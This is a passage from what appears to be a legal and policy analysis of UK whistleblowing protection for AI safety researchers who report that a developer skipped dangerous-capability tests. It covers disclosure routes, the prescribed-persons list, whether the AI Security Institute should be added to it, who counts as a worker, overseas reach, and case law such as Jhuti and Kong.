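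She did not win on every point. The Lefevre HR and Employment Law podcast says the tribunal did not accept the leak of the emails as a qualifying disclosure. Both sides had agreed that the emails did not show a decision to put animals before people. Hall's *Afghanistan evacuation whistleblower wins unfair dismissal case against FCDO* reports that her whistleblowing claim succeeded over the loss of her clearance but failed over her suspension. She also won an ordinary unfair dismissal claim, but not the claim for employees dismissed mainly for whistleblowing.

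Stewart's lawyers called the case the first of its kind, and it shows that a worker can win after going to the press without reporting internally. But an employment tribunal's decision doesn't bind other tribunals, and the facts were unusually favourable to Stewart. Another witness had already spoken publicly, and the people denying his account were in charge of the department. An AI researcher who is the first to reveal the skipped tests would have a harder case. The researcher's case would be closer to Stewart's if the company had publicly dismissed a colleague's warning that the researcher knew to be true.

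Protect (2026) attributes Stewart's choice partly to her having nowhere outside the civil service to take her concerns. AI staff could make the same argument, but they would have to explain why going to an MP or an existing regulator would not have been enough.

The tribunal also ordered Stewart to delete from her witness statement several passages about evidence to parliamentary committees, because parliamentary privilege prevents courts from questioning what people say in Parliament. If an AI executive misled a committee about safety testing, a researcher who went to the press to correct the record might be unable to use the executive's evidence to explain to a tribunal why they did so.

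A surgeon called Jesudason fared worse after making allegations about his hospital department. According to vLex, the Royal College of Surgeons investigated and found the department's care acceptable overall, but criticised how the hospital trust had handled his whistleblowing. Court proceedings revealed that he had lied about leaking documents to the magazine *Private Eye*, and he resigned. He claimed that the trust had subjected him to a detriment for whistleblowing, but the Court of Appeal dismissed his appeal in 2020. It held that the trust had rebutted his allegations to limit the damage from partly misleading information he had made public, not because he had made protected disclosures. An AI company could likewise defend a public rebuttal of a researcher's concerns as an attempt to correct the record, particularly if outside experts had already examined and largely rejected them.

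### Five ways to report the skipped tests

**An internal report** is the easiest to protect. The researcher should identify the model and its release date, say which tests are missing and explain how they know. If they raise the concern in a meeting, they should send a written note afterwards. Solicitors Journal's *Southam v Berkshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust* describes a health worker whose note of a meeting became important evidence. The Employment Appeal Tribunal criticised the original tribunal for treating one of her concerns as a "headline topic" without engaging with the note's contents, but she lost because the mistake did not affect the outcome.

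**An email to an MP** is easier to protect than a wider disclosure because MPs are prescribed persons. They cover the subjects assigned to the other bodies on the list, so the researcher must reasonably believe that the danger falls under one of those subjects. If so, the researcher needs neither a gateway nor proof that writing to an MP was reasonable. The same email to a member of the House of Lords would be a wider disclosure and would need both. A manager may understand "we shipped without the bio evals", but an MP probably won't, so the email should explain what the tests measure and why the company normally runs them.

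**A leak to a newspaper** is protected only if a gateway applies or the failure is exceptionally serious. The researcher's position is much better if they have already reported the problem and the company has kept selling the model. The documents should show the failure or come with an explanation that does. A release checklist with the test results left blank would be useful, but a manager's email complaining about delays might show nothing. The researcher can prove that the tests are missing without giving the journalist any dangerous biological information, and leaving it out would make a tribunal more likely to think the leak reasonable.

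**An open letter** must meet the same legal conditions and often contains too little information to qualify. The 2024 letter mostly argued for better protections and described risks across the industry, so a similar letter would probably not be a qualifying disclosure in the UK. To have a good chance of qualifying, a letter would have to name the model and the missing tests. Each signatory would also need to reasonably believe that the claim was substantially true. The researcher who checked the records would meet this requirement easily, but a colleague in another team who signed out of loyalty would find it harder.

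**A post on social media** can be short and still contain enough information to count as a disclosure, if it says which tests the company skipped and readers can tell which company and model the researcher means. In *Mr A Dunn v Altrad Services Limited*, an Employment Tribunal case in which the worker relied on a TikTok video, the list of issues began with whether he had disclosed information in it, just as it would for a letter. The researcher would find it harder to explain why it was reasonable to tell everyone at once, when a journalist could have checked the allegation first and an MP could have put questions to the company. The best answer would be that the company was publicly claiming to have run the tests, people were relying on that claim, and the researcher had already tried to get it corrected.

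## The UK list of official recipients and its gap on AI safety

An AI researcher who wants to report a concern to an official rather than a journalist has to find one on the government's list. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* names each prescribed person and the matters they can receive disclosures about. Earlier government guidance, *Whistleblowing prescribed persons guidance*, put the number of recipients at over 60, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Government Launches Consultation On Whistleblowing Regime* (2026) puts it at over 90. Some cover subjects as narrow as Scottish landfill tax, but none appears to cover AI safety.

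### How the list works

A minister adds a recipient by signing an order that amends the 2014 order. Parliament can object to the new order but doesn't have to approve it. According to UK Parliament's *Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026 Work package* (2026), a minister signed the latest amendment on 28 April 2026 and laid it before both Houses on 1 May. It took effect on 2 June, about a month before the period for objections ended. Parliament can also change the list directly. In 2024 it used an Act on digital markets to widen the entry for the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces competition and consumer law.

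Each recipient is listed only for certain matters. In early 2025 the business secretary was on the list for company misconduct and consumer safety, but not for trade sanctions. *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2025* added trade sanctions to that entry from 26 June 2025, and put the Treasury on the list for financial sanctions. Before then, an employee who told the business department that their firm was selling banned goods abroad would have had to argue that this counted as company misconduct.

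*Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, the government's guidance for recipients, says they can receive disclosures about matters within their remit. They must report on those disclosures every year, but they don't have to investigate each one. The *Prescribed Persons Annual Report 2025/26* from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, says only that the FCA "may act on this information".

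Even the FCA, which has strong powers, does not take significant action on most of the reports it receives. According to Akin's *UK Whistleblowing Update* (2026), it received 333 new reports between April and June 2026 and closed 395. It took significant action in 14 per cent of the closed cases, or about 55. Such action could mean enforcement, ordering an expert review of the firm, or restricting what the firm may do. Some of the other reports may still have told the FCA something useful.

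### AISI and the June 2026 changes

Before June 2026, the list included neither AISI nor a minister for science or technology, and no remit on it mentioned AI. The 2026 Order then added some recipients and changed the remits of others, according to the update history of the government's list, *Whistleblowing*. The Security Industry Authority (SIA) and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) announced that they had joined the list. The government's notice of the changes does not mention AI or AISI. AISI therefore does not appear to be a prescribed person as of 2 June 2026, though anyone about to make a report should check the current list.

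In July 2026, the new prime minister scrapped the science and technology department, which had been responsible for AI, and merged its work into a new business department (ITPro, *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*). The business secretary's entry presumably passes to the head of the new department, but the merger did not add AI to that entry. An AI worker could still use the existing wording on company misconduct or consumer safety. Since September 2025, however, the contact for company misconduct has been the Insolvency Service's intelligence team, which is not an obvious place to report a missing biological weapons test.

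A researcher who emails AISI about the skipped tests is therefore probably making a wider disclosure, the same category as an email to a newspaper. They would need a gateway, such as an earlier report to the employer, unless the failure was exceptionally serious. Choosing AISI would be easier to justify as reasonable than choosing a newspaper. A developer could solve this problem for its own staff by naming AISI in its whistleblowing procedure.

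A review published by the Department for Business and Trade in 2025 found that the technology sector as a whole, not only AI, has no specific recipient, and that three sectors account for 96 per cent of disclosures. Grant Thornton carried out the review and gathered its evidence in late 2023. Technology workers may have complained to their employers or kept quiet because they had no obvious official to tell, so the low share from other sectors doesn't show that their staff have little to report. The suggestions for change in the department's *Appendices A to K* include creating more recipients for specific sectors.

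### The nearest recipients

Several existing recipients could accept part of an AI safety concern. The table matches them to three versions of the evaluation example. In each version, the company skipped its tests for dangerous capabilities, which broke a legal duty (A), only its own safety policy (B) or no rule (C).

| Recipient | Nearest part of its remit | Variants it might take |
| --- | --- | --- |
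| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Services regulated under the Online Safety Act 2023 | A, if that Act required the tests |
| Information Commissioner | Compliance with data protection law | A, if the tests were needed to protect personal data |
| Health and Safety Executive (HSE), or the local council for most offices | Risks to the public connected with people's work | A, B and C, because of the danger |
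| Health secretary | Protecting the public in England from disease and other dangers to health | A, B and C, if the danger is biological |
| Cyber recipients | Security of network and information systems in sectors such as energy and drinking water | Normally none |
| FCA | Financial firms and markets | A or B, if the company misled investors or is a financial firm |
| CMA | Goods and services that harm consumers' interests | B, if the company misled customers |
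| Members of Parliament | Any matter on the list | Whatever another recipient can take |

Ofcom's remit over online safety dates from a 2023 amendment, *Amendments to the Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014*. The Online Safety Act regulates services that people use online, not the development of AI models. A chatbot that falls under the Act might need a risk assessment for illegal content, and a worker could tell Ofcom if the company faked it. But a developer can skip testing a model for biological weapons risks without breaching the Act, and might sell the model only to businesses, through a service the Act doesn't regulate.

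In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Reports*, the Information Commissioner's office said that it regularly engages with OpenAI and Anthropic as a supervisor and was monitoring the recent hacking incidents. A worker could report to the Commissioner that a model reveals people's medical records, or that an AI agent broke into a customer database. The skipped tests are outside the Commissioner's remit unless they were also meant to protect personal data.

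Health and safety inspectors have a much broader remit. The HSE can receive reports only about the workplaces and activities for which it enforces the law. Councils enforce it in most offices, so the researcher should probably write to the London borough where the company has its office. Councils can receive reports about matters that "may affect" the health and safety of any member of the public and arise from people's activities at work. Read literally, this covers a dangerous model, because engineers built and released it at work. "May affect" also sounds like a lower threshold than "likely", but the disclosure would still have to meet the "likely" test, where it applies, to qualify.

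The employer would argue that this entry covers hazards such as faulty machinery, not a stranger's misuse of software. But the researcher needs only a reasonable belief that the matter falls within the council's remit. It is less clear what the council would do next, because its inspectors know about shops and warehouses, and few of them could judge whether a language model gives useful help with anthrax.

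The health secretary is probably a better choice for a biological danger. That entry includes the public health work of the UK Health Security Agency, whose staff know about dangerous diseases even if they know less about AI. A model that could help start an epidemic is clearly relevant to protecting people from disease, though an employer could object that the entry concerns public health services, not the safety of a technology company's products. The entry is much less useful if the researcher fears the model could shut down a payments system.

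The cyber entries mostly cover regulators' work under the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which protect essential services, so they are less relevant to AI than they sound. An engineer at a water company could report that an AI agent had exposed the company's control systems. Someone at the company that built the agent would have more trouble reporting this, because the regulators in these entries oversee water or energy, not AI development.

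This could change if the government carries out its plans for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised amendments on reporting serious AI incidents and near misses. It would make sense for workers to take some AI concerns to a regulator with that job. But the regulator would not automatically become a prescribed person for those concerns, so the bill or a separate order might have to add it to the list for them. And if nothing had gone wrong, a skipped test might not count as a near miss.

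The FCA is relevant if a bank deploys an untested model, or if a developer subject to UK listing rules misleads its investors. It would rarely have authority over a privately owned American developer. For variant B, the CMA is usually a better choice. Its entry covers services that adversely affect consumers' interests, so the CMA could receive a report that the company falsely told customers it had tested the model. Council trading standards officers, who enforce consumer protection law, could receive the same report.

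A researcher unsure whether to write to the council or the health secretary can write to an MP instead, but an MP's remit has the same gaps as the rest of the list.

Variant A is hard to match to a recipient because none covers broken contracts in general, even though a broken contract with a customer is one of the easiest ways to make the disclosure qualify. The researcher would do better to tell the council or the health secretary about the danger and mention the contract as supporting evidence. Variant C is the hardest to bring within the statutory list of wrongdoing, but if the disclosure does qualify, several recipients can arguably take it.

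The broad entries can also hurt a researcher who goes straight to a newspaper because they believe AI safety has no prescribed person. The company could argue that the local council was one.

### How the security industry got a recipient

The SIA's addition shows how simple it can be to close a gap in the list. The SIA licenses security guards and other private security workers. It was not on the list before June 2026, so a guard who told it that a company was using unlicensed staff could not rely on the rules for prescribed persons. When ministers put the amending order before Parliament, the SIA said the change would close a gap it had asked them to close. The order took effect five weeks after a minister signed it.

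The SIA also had to prepare, so it consulted Protect, published guidance for whistleblowers and redesigned its reporting form to collect information its investigators could use. Workers can now report unlicensed security, suspected fraud and risks to public safety, either anonymously or confidentially. Solicitors already had a duty to report misconduct to the SRA, but it did not become a prescribed person until the same day.

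The SIA's remit on the list will probably need another amendment. It covers only the SIA's work as regulator of the private security industry. Under Martyn's Law, which requires many venues to prepare for terrorist attacks, the SIA will gain a new role, expected in spring 2027. It plans to have its remit on the list extended at the same time. Ministers responsible for AI could likewise extend a regulator's remit on the list whenever they give it a new AI duty.

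AISI would be harder to add to the list than the SIA was. The SIA had a defined industry, licensing rules and enforcement powers, so ministers could describe its remit based on its existing work. AISI has no licensing system and no statute that sets out its functions.

### Whether to add AISI

The best argument for adding AISI is its expertise. The Indian Express article *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes how AISI staff used thousands of automated prompts to get a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot. In May 2026 AISI had roughly 100 employees, some from intelligence agencies and technology companies, and they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. The researcher would not have to explain to them why a missing biological weapons test matters. Unlike a council, AISI could also run the test itself if it had access to the model.

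AISI also needs information from insiders, because its own testing can't show whether a company skipped tests. The government is spending heavily on the institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported another £120 million in October 2026. People who could tell AISI where to look should not have weaker protection for reporting to it than for reporting to the local council.

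The main objection is that AISI has no statutory powers, so it can't make a developer hand over test records or withdraw a model. In July 2025, an MP asked whether ministers would give it such powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister, replied that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). That October, a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, and Baroness Lloyd stressed its scientific research in her reply, also published by Parallel Parliament. Neither question was about whistleblowing. By August 2026, Narayan was willing to consider regulation to make companies test models before release, if it proved necessary.

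Regulating AI at the point of use doesn't help much with the evaluation example. A health regulator can examine how a hospital uses a model, but the developer skipped the tests before any hospital bought it.

AISI's lack of powers doesn't rule out adding it to the list. MPs are on the list, though they can't inspect or fine a company, and so is the NSPCC, a children's charity. Employment law protects the worker whether or not the recipient can punish anyone. But someone who risks their career to report a danger usually wants something done about it. In *Speaking up on the whistleblowing framework*, Harris, Morris and colleagues, who worked on the 2025 review, say the law was also meant to support a culture in which concerns lead to action. Adding AISI to the list would help people speak up, but it would do less to make developers act unless AISI also gained new powers.

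AISI's reliance on developers' cooperation is a more serious problem. To check the researcher's report, AISI might have to ask the company for the test results, and managers might then guess who had spoken to AISI. AISI would also have a reason to treat a company leniently if that company could end its access. Developers might share less with AISI if they thought their staff could report them to it.

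Recent events show that this access is fragile. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. In September 2026, AISI wrote that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but acknowledged that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

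These events support both sides of the argument. They suggest AISI could lose its access if it upset a developer or the American government, but reports from staff would be most valuable when AISI could not test the model itself.

Researchers might also doubt the independence of the AI Security Institute (AISI), which is part of the Cabinet Office. The government wants to use frontier models to find weaknesses in its own computer systems, and a researcher who thinks one of those models is unsafe might not want to report it to a body that answers to the same ministers. Parliament has also had trouble getting AISI's attention. In September 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business and Trade Committee, complained that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away. In his letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*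 (Byrne, 2026), he called the meeting central to the committee's inquiry into AI.

AISI's position inside government also has advantages. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, which set out the institute's original purpose, argued that only governments could run evaluations related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. A company's test records might also contain information that should not go to a charity or a newspaper. Several ministers are already prescribed persons, so AISI's place in the Cabinet Office does not prevent it from becoming one.

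An entry for AI safety should be manageable to draft. The health secretary's entry covers work done by government agencies, and ministers could similarly name a Cabinet Office minister in an entry that covers AISI's work. They could define the subject without waiting for an AI statute. The Environment Agency, for example, can receive reports of acts or omissions with an "actual or potential effect on the environment". Similar wording about the effect of advanced AI models on public safety would cover skipped tests even if nobody knew what the tests would have found.

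The case for adding AISI to the list seems stronger than the case against, provided that it keeps whistleblowers' names from the staff who negotiate access with developers and can pass reports to regulators with the power to act. Most current recipients have either the wrong remit or the wrong expertise. The October 2026 consultation asks whether workers need help finding the right recipient, and the government favours an AI-assisted tool for this. Such a tool could direct the researcher to the health secretary, but the list has no AI safety recipient for it to suggest.

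Even if AISI were added to the list and confirmed that the tests were missing, the researcher in variant C would still need to persuade a tribunal that a small chance of mass deaths is enough for the disclosure to qualify.

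## Who is covered by UK law, and how far it reaches abroad

The evaluation example rests on the assumptions that the safety researcher is a "worker" and that British employment law applies to their job. But AI developers also use contractors, agency staff and outside testers, and staff in a London office may report to managers in San Francisco. For many of the people who might discover the skipped tests, one or both assumptions would be disputable.

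### The definition of a worker

Section 230 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* defines workers as employees, who have a contract of employment, and people with any other contract to do work personally for someone else. The second group excludes anyone whose contract is with a client or customer of their own profession or business. A freelance engineer who spends a year on a developer's safety team is probably a worker. A consultant who audits a developer in March and a bank in April is probably not, because the developer would be a client of the consultant's own business.

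Judges read this definition generously. The claimant in *Clyde & Co LLP and another v Bates van Winkelhof* (UK Supreme Court, 2014) was a solicitor and a member of a law firm, with a fixed profit share of £103,000 a year. In November 2010 she reported that the managing partner of a Tanzanian firm had admitted paying bribes. Her own firm expelled her two months later. She claimed this was punishment for her report, which the firm denied. The Court of Appeal held that she could not be a worker, and was inclined to think that a worker must be in a subordinate position. The Supreme Court disagreed. It found that she was integral to the firm's business, that she could not sell her services as a solicitor to anyone else, and that the firm was plainly not her client.

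Lady Hale, who gave the main judgment, noted that a controlling shareholder who also works as the company's chief executive can be a worker. On that reasoning, even the founder of an AI company could qualify. She also approved an earlier decision that a family doctor who performed hair restoration surgery for a private company was its worker, despite having his own medical practice. A professor who spends one day a week on a developer's safety team could likewise be its worker.

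Section 43K, headed *Extension of meaning of “worker” etc. for Part IVA* (2014), widens the definition further for whistleblowing claims. It adds people supplied by an agency or other third party, if they did not largely set their own terms. It also adds some contractors who work off-site and can send someone else to do the job. This could help a data labeller who rates chatbot answers at home and sometimes passes tasks to a friend.

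An agency worker may have two employers under UK whistleblowing law. In *McTigue v University Hospital Bristol NHS Foundation Trust*, a tribunal struck out an agency employee's claim against the hospital trust where she had been placed. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the trust counted as her employer if it had substantially determined the terms of her work, even if the agency had done so too.

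### The people around an AI developer

| Person | Likely position |
| --- | --- |
| Employee | A worker |
| Agency worker | A worker, if the developer or the agency largely set the terms |
| Freelance contractor | A worker, unless the developer is a client of the contractor's own business |
| Employee of an outside testing firm | A worker of the testing firm, but often not of the developer |
| Former employee or contractor | Still a worker, because the definition includes people who "worked" under a contract |
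| Executive director | A worker, if they have a contract to do the job |
| Non-executive director | Generally not a worker |
| Trainee on a work placement | Usually a worker |
| Volunteer researcher | Generally not a worker |
| Job applicant | Not a worker |

Outside testers can claim against their own employer if it dismisses them for whistleblowing, but they may not be able to claim against the developer whose model they test. Suppose a developer hires a small firm to look for dangerous capabilities, and one of the firm's employees finds that the developer released the model before the tests had finished. She can report this to her employer or, because the developer is responsible for the failure, to the developer. If her employer then dismisses her to keep the contract, she can claim against the firm. But the developer might cut off her access to its models. To claim against the developer,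 she would have to show that the testing firm had supplied her to work for it, on terms she did not set herself. That is plausible if she sits with the developer's staff and takes instructions from its managers, and much less so if she works from her own office and sends in a report. The testing firm has no whistleblowing claim if the developer cancels its contract, since only individuals can be workers.

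An unpaid researcher needs either a contract or a place on a training scheme to be covered. Someone who tries to break a public chatbot as a hobby has neither. An academic who gets early access to a model in return for promised test results might have a contract, but could still struggle to show that they were working for the developer rather than for themselves or their university.

Courts have sometimes used human rights law to protect people the statute appears to exclude. In 2019, the Supreme Court extended whistleblowing protection to Claire Gilham, a district judge who had complained about failings in the courts and had no ordinary employment contract. In another case, described by Protect, Nigel MacLennan said he was forced out as a charity trustee after raising concerns about how the charity was run. The Employment Appeal Tribunal found a strong argument that his role was similar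 to an occupation. The CIPD, the professional body for human resources staff, still lists trustees among the people the law does not cover. A trustee of a charity that runs an AI laboratory could therefore argue for protection but might not succeed, and a non-executive director might make the same argument.

### Job applicants

In *Phyllis Sullivan v Isle of Wight Council* (2025), the Court of Appeal refused to extend whistleblower protection further, to job applicants. Sullivan had two unsuccessful interviews for finance jobs at the council. She then wrote to her MP, alleging that interviewers had abused her and that there were irregularities at a charity linked to one of them. The council investigated, rejected her complaint and refused her a second review. She claimed that this refusal was a detriment for whistleblowing, and that the law breached her human rights by protecting workers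 but not applicants.

Applicants to NHS bodies do have protection. Ministers gained the power to protect them in 2015, after a review by Sir Robert Francis warned that the health service could act as a monopoly and shut people out of work. While passing the same legislation, Parliament rejected an amendment covering all job applicants by 231 votes to 174. The court gave substantial weight to that vote and held that the difference in treatment was justified. It added that judges could not have reinterpreted the Act to include applicants anyway, because this would have conflicted with a basic feature of the legislation.

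The reason for protecting NHS applicants applies quite well to frontier AI. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and if they all refuse to hire a safety researcher, the researcher may have to change career. But after *Sullivan*, the researcher would have to make that argument to Parliament, where Protect has been campaigning for wider coverage.

The gap also makes protection depend, oddly, on when a new employer learns of the disclosure. In an earlier case that Sullivan's lawyers relied on, a worker could claim against his current employer over a disclosure he had made in a previous job. If a rival developer hires the researcher, then learns about the report on the skipped tests and dismisses them for it, they can claim, but they can't if it finds out before the interview and rejects them. The researcher's former employer is still liable if it gives them a bad reference because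 of the report.

### How courts decide whether British law applies

The Employment Rights Act doesn't set a geographical limit on most of its protections. Parliament repealed the Act's section on work outside Great Britain and left the courts to decide when the protections apply there. Lord Justice Gross summarised the case law in the Court of Appeal's decision in *Foreign and Commonwealth Office & Ors v Bamieh* (2019). Most of the earlier cases were about unfair dismissal, but courts also use them as the starting point for whistleblowing claims.

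In *Lawson v Serco* (2006), Lord Hoffmann said that the right not to be unfairly dismissed, read literally, covered employees anywhere in the world, which Parliament could not have intended. The law generally applies to people who work in Great Britain, but he gave examples of possible exceptions, including an employee posted abroad to work for a business conducted in Britain.

*Ravat v Halliburton* (2012) involved a man who lived in Great Britain but worked in Libya for four weeks at a time, for an employer based near Aberdeen. The Supreme Court held that he could claim because his employment had a strong enough connection with Great Britain and its employment law to overcome the general rule about the place of work. Someone who both lives and works abroad needs an "especially strong" connection. A British teacher at a European school in Germany met that standard in *Duncombe* (2011). The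 British government employed him under a contract governed by English law, and the school was an international enclave with little connection to Germany.

Courts compare the strength of these connections, not the quality of the laws, so a worker in California can't gain British protection by showing that American law protects them less.

### Four postings

The easiest case is a Londoner whose contract is with the American parent company, because they work in Great Britain. It does not matter that the employer is foreign, that it pays them partly in American shares or that their manager is in California.

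A Briton based in San Francisco will usually have no claim in the UK. A British passport is only a weak connection to the UK if they live and work in California and have a contract with an American company. They would have a better argument if a London company had sent them for six months to finish one of its own projects and expected them back. That argument becomes weaker the longer they stay and the more they work for the American company.

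It is less clear whether the law covers an engineer who lives in Lisbon and works remotely for a London company. Because they live and work abroad, they need an especially strong connection with Britain. It would help if they had moved from London while keeping the same job, worked only for the British business, reported to managers in London and had a contract under English law. Their case would be much weaker if the company had recruited them in Portugal to serve its Portuguese customers. If they kept a home in London and spent alternate months in Lisbon, their case would be closer to that of the man who travelled to Libya.

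The last posting is an American employee's secondment to London. Someone who moves to the London office for two years should normally be protected during the secondment, even if the parent keeps them on its payroll. They may also be able to treat the London subsidiary as their employer under section 43K, because the parent has supplied them to work for it. A researcher who flies in for a two-week project still has a job in America and probably gets no British protection. The case is harder if someone reports the skipped tests in London and is dismissed a month after returning to San Francisco. They would argue that the report and the reasons for the dismissal arose in London, and the company would reply that they were working in San Francisco when it dismissed them.

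### Colleagues and managers overseas

A whistleblower can claim against individual colleagues who retaliate, as well as against the employer. *Bamieh* limits such claims when the colleagues are abroad. Maria Bamieh was a British prosecutor whom the Foreign Office had seconded to an EU mission in Kosovo. She raised concerns about possible corruption, and in 2014 the Foreign Office did not renew her contract, saying that the mission was shrinking. She brought claims against the Foreign Office and against two colleagues it had separately seconded to the mission, one of them her line manager.

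The Foreign Office accepted that the tribunal could hear her claims against it, but the Court of Appeal held that the tribunal could not hear her claims against her colleagues. She had never worked with them in the UK and knew them only through the mission, so having the same employer was "little more than happenstance". The judges also thought it would be anomalous for British law to apply to some members of an international team but not others, particularly as few other countries made co-workers personally liable.

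An AI researcher in London could distinguish *Bamieh* because they work in Britain and deal with a manager in California as part of the same business. But the rule on co-workers applies only if both have the same legal employer. If the London subsidiary employs the researcher and the American parent employs the manager, the researcher would have to rely on another part of the rule, which covers agents acting with the employer's authority. The same problem arises if the parent cancels the researcher's shares without involving the subsidiary. It is simpler to claim against the subsidiary for its own actions, such as dismissing the researcher because of the report.

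The Court of Appeal in *Bamieh* left open whether an employer is liable for the acts of overseas staff who are themselves outside the reach of British law. In *Court of Appeal rules on liability of overseas co-workers for whistleblowing*, Lewis Silkin expected the next stage of the case to settle this. But according to Personnel Today, the Foreign Office paid Bamieh £422,900 before the hearing without admitting liability, so the tribunal never had to decide.

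### Wrongdoing and regulators abroad

Unlike where the whistleblower works, where the wrongdoing happened does not affect coverage. Under section 43B(2), the failure can occur in the UK or elsewhere, and either British or foreign law can apply to it. The London researcher can therefore report that a team in California skipped the tests.

This matters for AI because the UK has no frontier AI statute for developers to break. If an American state required developers to follow their published safety policies, breaking a policy would also break a legal obligation, and the London researcher could treat variant B as variant A. The same subsection doesn't help the Briton in San Francisco, who needs a connection between their own job and Great Britain, and nobody in *Bamieh* suggested that it helped with that question.

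A foreign regulator does not become a prescribed person just because it does similar work to a British one, so an email from the London researcher to an American agency is normally a wider disclosure. The researcher would do best to report to the employer first. Telling a regulator with power over the parent company should then be easier to justify than telling a newspaper.

The researcher does not have to meet the conditions for a wider disclosure if the company's whistleblowing procedure authorises staff in every country to contact that regulator. Multinational companies that copy an American policy into their British staff handbook may have given their staff this protection without meaning to. The researcher could also report the matter to a British prescribed person whose remit covers it, and ask that body to alert its American counterpart.

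### American contracts

American employers' contracts often apply the law of a US state and send disputes to private arbitration. Neither clause can remove a London worker's statutory protection. Under section 204 of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, it doesn't matter which country's law governs the contract. Section 203 voids any term that would exclude the Act or stop someone from bringing a tribunal claim, with limited exceptions such as a settlement that meets strict conditions. A researcher who agreed to arbitration when hired can therefore still bring a whistleblowing claim in a British tribunal.

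A choice-of-law clause matters more for someone who works abroad. In *Duncombe*, Lady Hale counted the English-law contracts in the teachers' favour because they affected what protection both sides would expect. A contract under Californian law would count against the engineer in Lisbon, but it would not be decisive. An employer cannot give staff in San Francisco a right to claim under the British Act merely by choosing English law for their contracts, because the staff still need a sufficient connection with Great Britain.

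Both clauses can still apply to disputes outside the Act. For example, American law may govern a dispute over the parent's calculation of a bonus or the terms of a share plan, and an arbitrator may hear the case. The company could also start an arbitration in the US over an alleged leak, and the researcher would then face proceedings in two countries. Whether a contract can forbid the disclosure itself is a separate question of confidentiality law.

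## What a UK whistleblower can claim, and how claims fare

Suppose the researcher in London tells a manager about the skipped tests. The company stops inviting them to release meetings and dismisses them three months later. The researcher may have one claim under section 47B of the Employment Rights Act, which covers detriments such as the exclusion from meetings, and another under section 103A, which covers the dismissal. The two sections require different links between the report and the company's actions.

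### Detriment and dismissal

A detriment claim succeeds if the disclosure materially (more than trivially) influenced the employer's treatment of the worker. A section 103A claim succeeds only if the disclosure was the sole or principal reason for the dismissal.

If the company cut the researcher's job mainly to save money, but a manager also held the report against them, the section 103A claim would fail. A freelance contractor dropped for the same reasons would have a stronger claim, even though their work is less secure. Section 103A covers only employees, so the contractor would claim for a detriment and have to meet only the easier test.

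### When a manager hides the real reason

In a large company, the person who signs the dismissal letter may know nothing about the disclosure. The UK Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Jhuti* (2019). Ms Jhuti blew the whistle during her trial period at Royal Mail, and her line manager responded by bullying her and creating a false record of poor performance. The company asked another employee to decide whether to dismiss her. Ms Jhuti was off work with stress, anxiety and depression and could not present her case. The decision-maker had no reason to doubt the record and dismissed her for poor performance.

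The Court of Appeal considered only what the decision-maker believed, so Jhuti lost. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this. It held that if someone above the employee in the hierarchy wants them dismissed for whistleblowing and hides this behind an invented reason that the decision-maker adopts, the whistleblowing counts as the reason for the dismissal.

The rule in Jhuti would help an AI researcher whose team lead invents bad performance ratings that a distant HR department then relies on. But the court called the facts of that case extreme. The rule doesn't obviously cover a hostile peer review by a colleague of equal rank, and it doesn't help if the manager's complaint is sincere.

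### When the employer objects to how the concern was raised

Ling Kong was head of financial audit at a bank and received excellent appraisals every year. In October 2018 she told the head of legal, Jenny Harding, that a contract template designed for lending between banks was unsuitable for the bank's deals with other companies. Harding walked out and slammed the door. Kong emailed her the next day, saying she had raised the point privately because it was "a reflection of legal awareness" and might have embarrassed Harding if it had appeared in the audit report. The employment tribunal thought the email conciliatory, but Harding took it as an attack on her ability and said she could no longer work with Kong. The bank dismissed Kong about six weeks later.

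The tribunal found that Harding had reacted partly to the disclosures themselves, so Kong would have won a detriment claim over Harding's behaviour if she had brought it in time. Her section 103A claim failed because the managers who dismissed her had not looked into her audit concerns and believed that she had behaved unacceptably towards a senior colleague. Kong could not rely on *Jhuti*, because Harding's distress was genuine.

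The Court of Appeal upheld this decision in *Kong v Gulf International Bank* (2022). It said that an employer's reason for dismissal can be genuinely separate from the disclosure even when the two are connected. Kong could have criticised the use of the template without spelling out what this implied about Harding's competence. The tribunal's view that she had behaved broadly reasonably did not matter, because the question was what the decision-makers genuinely thought.

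Protect intervened to argue that employers should be able to treat a worker's conduct as separate from the whistleblowing only if it was serious misconduct or wholly unreasonable. The court refused to set any such threshold. Protect's *Court of Appeal passes down judgment on Kong vs Gulf International Bank* (2022) called the result "a worrying decision" because an employer could now dismiss someone for how they raised a concern, even if they did so reasonably.

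The court did offer whistleblowers some reassurance. It said that employers will rarely be able to treat upset or implied criticism as a separate reason, because disclosures naturally cause both. It also said that tribunals should look especially hard at the employer's explanation when the whistleblower has done nothing wrong. Lord Justice Underhill denied that the decision created a general gap in whistleblower protection. However, Kong had not behaved badly, which makes these statements less reassuring.

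### What *Kong* means for safety staff

Like auditors, AI safety researchers are paid to find fault with their colleagues' work. It is hard to say "nobody ran the biological weapons tests" without implying that whoever approved the release was careless. Under *Kong*, the law should normally protect that implied criticism. It might not protect "The head of evaluations doesn't understand her own tests", even if this is true and politely put. The safest course is to criticise the tests without commenting on the people responsible for them.

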